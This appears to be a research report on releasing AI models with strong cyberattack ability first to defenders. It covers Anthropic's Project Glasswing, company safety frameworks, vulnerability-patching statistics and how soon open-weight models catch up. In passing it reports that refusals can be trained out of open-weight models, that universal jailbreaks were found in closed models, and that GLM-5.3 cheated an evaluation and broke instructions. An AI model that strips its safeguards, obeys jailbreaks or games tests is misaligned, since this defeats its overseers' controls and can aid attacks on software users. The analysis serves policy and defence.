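None of these arrangements can protect an open-weight model after its release. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away and run it without classifiers or monitoring. The US government had Fable 5 switched off within hours. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration exploit, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

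Limits on who can download a model's parameters may not last. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Project Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview through servers run by Anthropic or cloud companies, so a dishonest partner could misuse the model but would have no copy of its parameters to share.

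A developer of open-weight models must therefore decide on safeguards before release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. This is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could do without the safeguards. But its result can go out of date if people later find better ways to train the model or connect it to better tools.

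### What the companies' rules require

Each of the three companies has a written safety framework setting out what it must do before releasing a dangerous capability. The rules are mainly about whether safeguards are good enough, with little about dates.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys such a model, and at the "Critical" threshold it must also have safeguards during development. Restricting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard, so the framework permits a defender-first release but does not require one.

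The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, the company must make a written case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must approve the case before general release. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to prompt early work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google released the model because it had not reached the critical level, and reported that it had sped up its work on safeguards.

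Mythos Preview had the most restrictive of these releases, but Anthropic stated in the model's system card (the technical report published with it) that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required withholding the model from the public. Since February 2026, the policy has relied less on fixed conditions for going ahead and more on published reports in which Anthropic assesses its models' risks. Anthropic decided on Project Glasswing separately from the policy, and it or another company could decide differently in the same position.

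In these versions, none of the frameworks sets a minimum head start for defenders or a deadline for repairing a safeguard that fails. They also don't make release depend on how many outside machines have been patched, so a developer can release a model the day after its safeguards pass the tests, even if defenders have fixed hardly any of the flaws the model can find. After the June recall, Anthropic promised to give the US government access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release, but did not say how many days before.

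Competition can also affect when developers release capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and does not add meaningfully to the overall risk. A developer that wants to wait for patches may no longer have a reason to wait once a rival has released the same capability.

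Commercial pressure also discourages waiting. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked most requests in that field, but Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". It chose to release the model with the broad classifier and narrow it later. If that classifier erred, it mostly did so by blocking harmless requests, whereas a developer that releases a loose safeguard and tightens it later gives attackers a chance to misuse the model in the meantime.

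The final table puts the releases side by side. The interval runs from the first outside access, leaving out invited testers, to general release.

| Model | First outside access | Safeguards at that point | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019, smallest size | None on the model | 5 November 2019, largest size | 264 days |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | Waiting list and review of uses | 18 November 2021 | 525 days |
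| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Trained refusals, which users can remove | 5 August 2025 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Classifiers; identity checks for advanced security work | Same day, for paying users | 0 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Several weeks before 7 April 2026 | Access for selected organisations only | Never | At least 63 days until Fable 5, the first public model of its class |
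| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Access for the highest vetted tiers only | None | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Classifiers, a weaker model for flagged requests, 30-day data retention | 9 June 2026; offline from 12 June to 1 July | 0 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Access for partners only; cyber classifiers lifted | None | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Cyber and biology classifiers, weaker models for flagged requests | 9 November 2026 | 0 days |
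| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Vetting, with safeguards that depend on the access level | None | – |

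## Did giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first make software safer?

Early access to Claude Mythos Preview probably helped large software companies find and publish many more flaws in their own products. The companies fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before. Nobody has yet shown that attackers exploited fewer flaws as a result. In open-source software, where volunteers do much of the repair work, the model found flaws far faster than people could check and fix them.

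### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic published its first count of suspected flaws in open-source code. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical in severity.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
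| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The largest drop comes at the first check, in which six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, tried to reproduce each suspected flaw and reassessed its severity. Someone then looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. People had checked only 28% of the 6,202 this way. False positives were a smaller problem, since 90.6% of the checked flaws were real. If the unchecked ones are similar, the full list contains nearly 3,900 flaws that deserve a high or critical rating.

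Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Several maintainers had told the company that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to report more slowly to give them time to write patches. Slower reporting is reasonable then, because a report protects nobody until a maintainer can act on it, and it might leak in the meantime. Other maintainers wanted all the reports at once. Anthropic had passed on 175 of the 530 reported flaws without a human check.

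Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said this was because many reports were still within the usual 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who write patches had too much to do. It also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out the 455 flaws that were still open.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. But publishing those details before the flaws were patched would have helped attackers. Anthropic's compromise is a public ledger with a hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Until then, outsiders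 cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

### Firefox: 271 fixes in one release

Repairs went much faster at Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser and could fix the code itself. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

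The 271 flaws varied in severity. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* notes that the advisory has only 41 CVE entries, three credited to Claude, and describes the rest as less serious flaws or general hardening. But Mozilla often puts many internally found memory flaws under a single CVE number, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of serious flaws.

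Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a sudden improvement in the quality of AI-written reports. A few months earlier, open-source projects had known them mostly as "unwanted slop" that took seconds to produce and much longer to disprove.

### The count in November

The count for all severities shows how the open-source work went after May. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

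| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 23 of these flaws a week over the period, while the number reported grew by about 149 a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled.

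Critics often use a lower figure than Anthropic's own total of 629 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 in the public ledger, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the number. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. VulnCheck (2026) had counted 202 fixes in September, so the ledger grew by only 15 in two months.

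Dividing either number by 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this total includes every distinct crash or suspicion the models produced, before anyone had checked it. Anthropic's 94.2% success rate is flattering because it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or sees no need to fix it.

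Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, and their quality seems to vary greatly between projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck's count, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine awaited assessment. By contrast, pancake (2026), who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, describes in *Myths in R2Land* receiving 372 reports in one email and finding no false positives among them.

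cURL is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there was probably little left to find. But accurate reports are also a burden. radare2 is one person's hobby project, and its rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours. Even at one fix a day, 372 reports would take a year. Mozilla had over 100 developers working on Firefox, by pancake's account.

Anthropic has tried to ease the bottleneck. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, though they have to check the findings themselves. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reports that Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to pay for patching. Patching has been easier for companies that own their code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security had used Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch over 2,100 flaws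 in three weeks.

The dashboard leaves out most of what the partners did. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches never appears on the dashboard. By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, but outsiders can check only those the partners publish.

### Thirteen firms with the model, 267 without

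*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses those published flaws to estimate the effect of access to Mythos Preview. It compares 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. The 13 are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison covers the six months before April 2026 and the six months starting that April.

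The method compares growth in the two groups. Suppose that published flaws rose from 100 a month to 260 at firms with access, and from 100 to 120 at firms without it. Without access, the first group would presumably also have risen by a fifth, to 120. The method therefore attributes the rest of the increase, from 120 to 260, or about 117%, to access.

In the real data, the rise was about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an average of 29. Mosk also sorted the flaws by type. The percentages below are calculated from the study's estimates.

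| Type of flaw | Rise relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 119% |
| High impact | 151% |
| Exploitable remotely without a password or other credentials | 111% |
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 105% |
| Present in many versions of the product | 79% |

Memory errors are the easiest type for AI to find, because a crash shows that the error is real. But flaws that require an understanding of what the software should do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much. The extra flaws were also rated no less serious than earlier ones.

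Mosk checked whether the firms were publishing old flaws they had held back by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry. A vendor usually reserves the number once it accepts that a flaw exists. The median time fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not rise relative to the number at Chinese firms. This makes a backlog unlikely, although a vendor that finds a flaw itself can delay reserving the number until the patch is ready.

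The growth was uneven across firms. Before the launch, Google published 70 flaws a month, and after June it published 671 a month. The Linux Foundation went from 8.9 to 9.5, and JPMorganChase published none at any point. The 120% estimate weights each firm about equally. Giving more weight to the firms with the most flaws results in a threefold increase.

### Fixing speed and outside researchers

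Mosk found no sign that vendors became slower at fixing flaws. The evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports outside researchers' discoveries to vendors and records the dates. Firms with access to the model fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access, pass other people's fixes on to their users. They still took a median of one day to do so for flaws in the 13 firms' software.

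Both measures include only published flaws, so they miss any that an overloaded team has put aside. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, the 10,000 serious flaws that all the partners had found by May would take 21 months to publish. This comparison is rough, since the two figures cover different firms and a company can often fix its own online service without publishing anything. But Mosk, too, thinks a shortage of people to write fixes may be delaying publication of the remaining flaws.

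The programme also affected independent researchers, who search other companies' products for flaws, often for bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop publishing altogether.

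If this reading is right, vendors' own searches pushed outside researchers towards software that had received less attention, which would benefit people who never had the model. But the effect on any one researcher is small. Those who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code each found about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may also have begun in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

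Outside reports to the firms roughly tripled overall, from 18 to 54 per firm each month, so the 57% does not reflect a drop in the total. Most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, and they are more likely to exploit flaws in the partners' widely used products than in other software. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026.

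| Firms | Published flaws | Exploited by October 2026 | Exploited within 90 days | Share of exploited flaws already under attack when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with access | 9,246 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 57% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 5,287 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 44% |
| Chinese firms | 3,906 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 25% |
| All others | 84,790 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 41% |

After the launch, the share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. Mosk tracks every flaw for 30 days, so the fall is not simply due to attackers having had less time to exploit recent flaws.

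The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably, so the fall in the share of published flaws that were exploited does not mean that attacks fell by two-thirds. For example, if a hypothetical firm publishes 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two, the share is 2%. If a new AI tool then raises the total to 300 and attackers still exploit two, the share falls to about 0.7%.

| What happens | Published | Exploited | Share exploited |
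|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Attackers ignore the 200 extra flaws | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| They ignore them, and the tool also finds one of the original two first | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| They exploit the extra flaws at the old rate | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |

In the second row, the share falls by two-thirds, although customers suffer as many attacks as before. The tool prevents an attack only in the third row. In the last row, the share remains stable while the number of exploited flaws triples.

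The real firms most resemble the second row. Of the flaws published in their software each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share of flaws exploited to the larger number published.

However, the count is too imprecise to settle the question. It compares the 13 firms with large non-Chinese ones and covers only flaws published up to May. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Published flaws rose by about two-thirds in April and May, which would lower the share exploited by 40% even if the number exploited had not changed. In this comparison, the share exploited within three months fell by more than that, about two-thirds. The additional fall may be due to chance, or attackers may have exploited somewhat fewer flaws.

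The same uncertainty means the study could have missed some harm. Before the launch, attackers began exploiting about 0.45% of the 13 firms' flaws in the 90 days after publication. The firms published about 340 flaws a month, so a rise of two-thirds adds about 230. If attackers exploited those at the same rate, there would be about one more exploited flaw a month, far too few for the study to detect.

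Attackers did have more flaws to exploit. The number of flaws in the firms' software with public exploit code grew roughly as fast as the number published, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Mosk suggests that attackers can handle only a limited number of flaws and pick the most rewarding. If so, the result depends on that limit, which AI could remove.

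VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers ordinarily use about 1% of CVEs within 90 days, which would be four or five of the 442, so two could easily be chance. A successful programme should also produce a low number, since it aims to fix flaws before attackers use them.

Proving that a programme has pre-empted attackers requires a fall in zero-days, and Mosk did not find one. A fall might take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year. A number that small often varies by about five through chance, so even a drop to 18 would be hard to distinguish from luck. RAND's low rediscovery rate also suggests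 that attackers and defenders may mostly find different flaws, in which case a defender has to fix many flaws to remove one that an attacker already has.

### How much of this is due to Mythos Preview?

Having only 13 firms with access is less of a problem for the estimate of published flaws than for the estimate of attacks. Mosk estimated the effect for each firm separately and tested the average, and a rise that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). The rise is still at least 100% when any one firm is left out. Rerunning the analysis with a pretend launch date of April 2025 showed no effect, so the firms had not already been pulling ahead a year earlier.

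The comparison with China is weaker. Five companies account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws, and three of them mainly make routers and other network equipment. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If Chinese firms had become more secretive after the launch, the effect of access would have been exaggerated, but Mosk found no sign of this. The number of flaws they published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month. But most of the 267 firms are tiny and publish nothing in a typical month. Using only the 27 best-known firms lowers the estimate from 120% to about 90%.

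The rise was only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months. Some of the 26 may have had access, because Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. Oracle is one of the 26, and its monthly count of published flaws rose from 28 before the launch to 67 in April and May and then to 719. Either Oracle got access at some point, or a company could achieve that growth with other tools.

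Chinese firms also lacked the other leading American models, so the 120% estimate may include the benefit of using those models. Mosk separates out the change that began in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and this lowers the part due to Mythos Preview to about 63%.

Reports from individuals with no known employer, who had no access to Mythos Preview, tripled from 11 to 33 per firm each month. This is the strongest evidence against a large effect. The firms' own teams improved more sharply, from four credited flaws a month to 32. That increase is the best sign that access mattered, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Better public models and greater interest in these products probably explain much of the rest.

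Money is another possible cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on searching. The partners had usage credits from Anthropic. In the spring, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in cURL, whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch considers the model's advantage clearer in writing exploits, which also helps defenders confirm suspected flaws.

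The rise extended well beyond the 13 firms. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The organisations include Adobe, Samsung and SAP as well as launch partners such as Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic also did not choose its partners at random. They are some of the world's largest software companies, with security staff who can check findings and write patches. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a small vendor would achieve with the same model, and radare2's experience suggests that such a vendor might struggle.

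### Which interval became shorter?

The interval that demonstrably shrank is the time that flaws went undiscovered in the partners' products. The firms' own teams found eight times as many flaws, including some present in many versions of the software, and published them with patches. Nobody can say how much time this saved, because without the programme someone might have found a given flaw a month or ten years later. The evidence that the interval shrank is also stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview was the main cause.

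The time from report to patch stayed about the same for the flaws Mosk could observe. For open-source projects, the growing number of unpatched reports suggests that this time increased.

Neither Mosk nor Anthropic measured how soon users installed the patches. Mosk's data end with the vendor's or distributor's fix, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a patch may not have reached many machines. Installation largely determines who benefits. Suppose a product has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would find and use 20 of them over the next year. The vendor finds all 1,000 first and publishes patches, and attackers then build exploits for five flaws they would otherwise have missed. The number of dangerous flaws falls from 20 to zero for an owner who installs every patch at once, but rises to 25 for an owner who installs none.

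## How long before attackers have the same capability?

In November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an open-weight model roughly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at attacking simulated company networks became available. It is still unsettled whether any open-weight model can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

Defenders lose their head start when attackers obtain an equally capable model, whatever the developer planned. Attackers can download an open-weight model, use a rival company's product, copy or steal a model, or use a public version with weak safeguards. Open-weight models give the best measurements of how long this takes because their release dates are public and outsiders can test them.

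### Reading a lag from release dates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well. The capability lag is the time between their release dates.

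AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with no security training to ones that need about ten years' experience. AISI also placed the models in simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

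| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Equal to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Equal to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Equal to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

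AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which was the best open-weight model it had tested. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because the result comes from only a few networks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long job, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

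Other measurements are similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research estimated the gap at 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks. Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two, compared with tests whose questions are private.

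This lag can be measured only for abilities that open models have already matched. AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. If open models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would catch up 11 to 14 months after 7 April, between March and June 2027.

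### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best models.

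Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker with ten similar targets would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. Real targets would be harder, because The Last Ones has no defenders and failed attempts raise no alarm. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

Z.ai, an open-weight developer, announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and it held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, CyberGym, and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result is weak evidence of which model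 is best, because Epoch considers that benchmark too easy to separate the leading models.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October to March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release instead gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview, so the evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up with it is ambiguous. High scores also need checking for cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at some multistage attacks but break instructions in a separate evaluation.

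Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and promised the parameters by 4 November. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws:

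| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability with an open release. Curbing the model's hacking ability kept it below DeepSeek's model on this test, but lowered its score by less than ten percentage points. The score had risen by nearly 48 points in 99 days, so the reduction probably delayed attackers by weeks, not months.

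On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the first open-weight model to reach that level on its simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus and other basic protection; attacker starts inside | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 in 10 |
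| Similar company with patched machines; attacker starts outside | 1 in 10 | None; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured company with no known way in | None in 12 | None in 12 |

The samples are too small to show which model is better. Three successes against two would be unsurprising even if one model were twice as reliable. The networks also had no defenders, and the first two contained an attack path put there on purpose. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack on the second network cost about $42.

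Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has presumably caught up with Mythos Preview at attacks of this kind. If Moonshot kept to its date, attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro 211 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. That is at the late end of the four-to-seven-month forecast and well before the forecast based on the older trend. The lag was about four and a half months when measured from the release of Mythos 5 in June.

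The tests did not cover writing exploits, where Epoch found Mythos Preview's lead was clearest. Moonshot's in-house scores suggest that open models have improved greatly at this since July, but Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. Those models have also improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the well-secured network in every run it completed.

### Rivals, copies, theft and misuse

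A rival company can catch up much sooner than an open-weight developer can. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch explains that several such comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI later tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a harder network, which no model had completed before, in three.

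By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above even Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A rival therefore took about three months to catch up on that test with the model Anthropic announced in April. But testers usually switch off the safeguards on closed models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not have had the same help with an attack.

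Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and similar answers alone would not prove distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of training on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so any copying from the public version must have come late in training.

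The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. This is plausible, because a copy learns only from the answers it gets, and Fable 5 passes most requests for exploits to an older model. Safeguards on a public model can therefore slow the copying of its hacking skills. They do less to stop developers from copying its general programming ability, and a developer can then add its own hacking practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

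Theft could end defenders' head start immediately. There is little public evidence about theft, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it, but Meta's LLaMA and the National Security Agency's EternalBlue both leaked. A dishonest employee at one of Project Glasswing's partners could share only access to the model, which Anthropic can cut off.

Adding partners protects more software but also increases that risk, because each partner is another place where access can leak. If each organisation had a one-in-1,000 chance per month (an invented rate) of letting an attacker use its access, 50 organisations would have about a 30% chance of at least one such case in seven months, and 200 would have about a 75% chance.

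Attackers can also misuse a model that is already public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A company can fix a jailbreak in a model it hosts, but an attacker may have finished using it by then. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build exploits from patches, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Someone who gets past those safeguards therefore gains part of the restricted ability.

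Better tools can supply some of the rest. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, reports that the security engineer Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, older models that anyone could buy access to. It also reports that in May, Google stopped an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Some attackers therefore had useful AI help while Mythos Preview was still ahead of every open-weight model.

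### Is the lag long enough for repairs?

Patches need to reach machines before the lag ends. The table gives a simple estimate that assumes the share of unpatched machines halves every 87 days, the median from Moody's. It treats a month as 30 days and compares patches that are ready on the first day with patches that take 90 days to find and write.

| Attackers catch up after | Still unpatched, if patches are ready on day 0 | Still unpatched, if patches are ready on day 90 |
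|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38% | 79% |
| 7 months | 19% | 38% |
| 10 months | 9% | 19% |

The second column is closer to what a defender-first release can achieve, because the partners must first look for flaws. Shortening the lag from seven months to four raises the unpatched share by 41 percentage points in that column, compared with 19 if patches were ready at once.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The 87 days apply to exploited flaws, but most flaws that a programme like Project Glasswing finds are in Moody's slower group. If that group's median of 107 days is used as the half-life, 46% of machines would still be unpatched after four months and 26% after seven, even if every patch were ready on the first day. A small group of very slow owners would raise the unpatched share further, mostly at the longer lags.

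Many flaws also have no patch to install. Two days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched. Some of those reports were recent, and if attackers gain the same capability seven months after defenders, a flaw found in month six leaves defenders only one month to fix it.

Once a patch is public, attackers may be able to use a weaker model, but the estimate also assumes that they can do nothing until they have an equal one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. If a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could read files on the user's computer.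 For flaws like these, the danger begins when the defenders' fix becomes visible.

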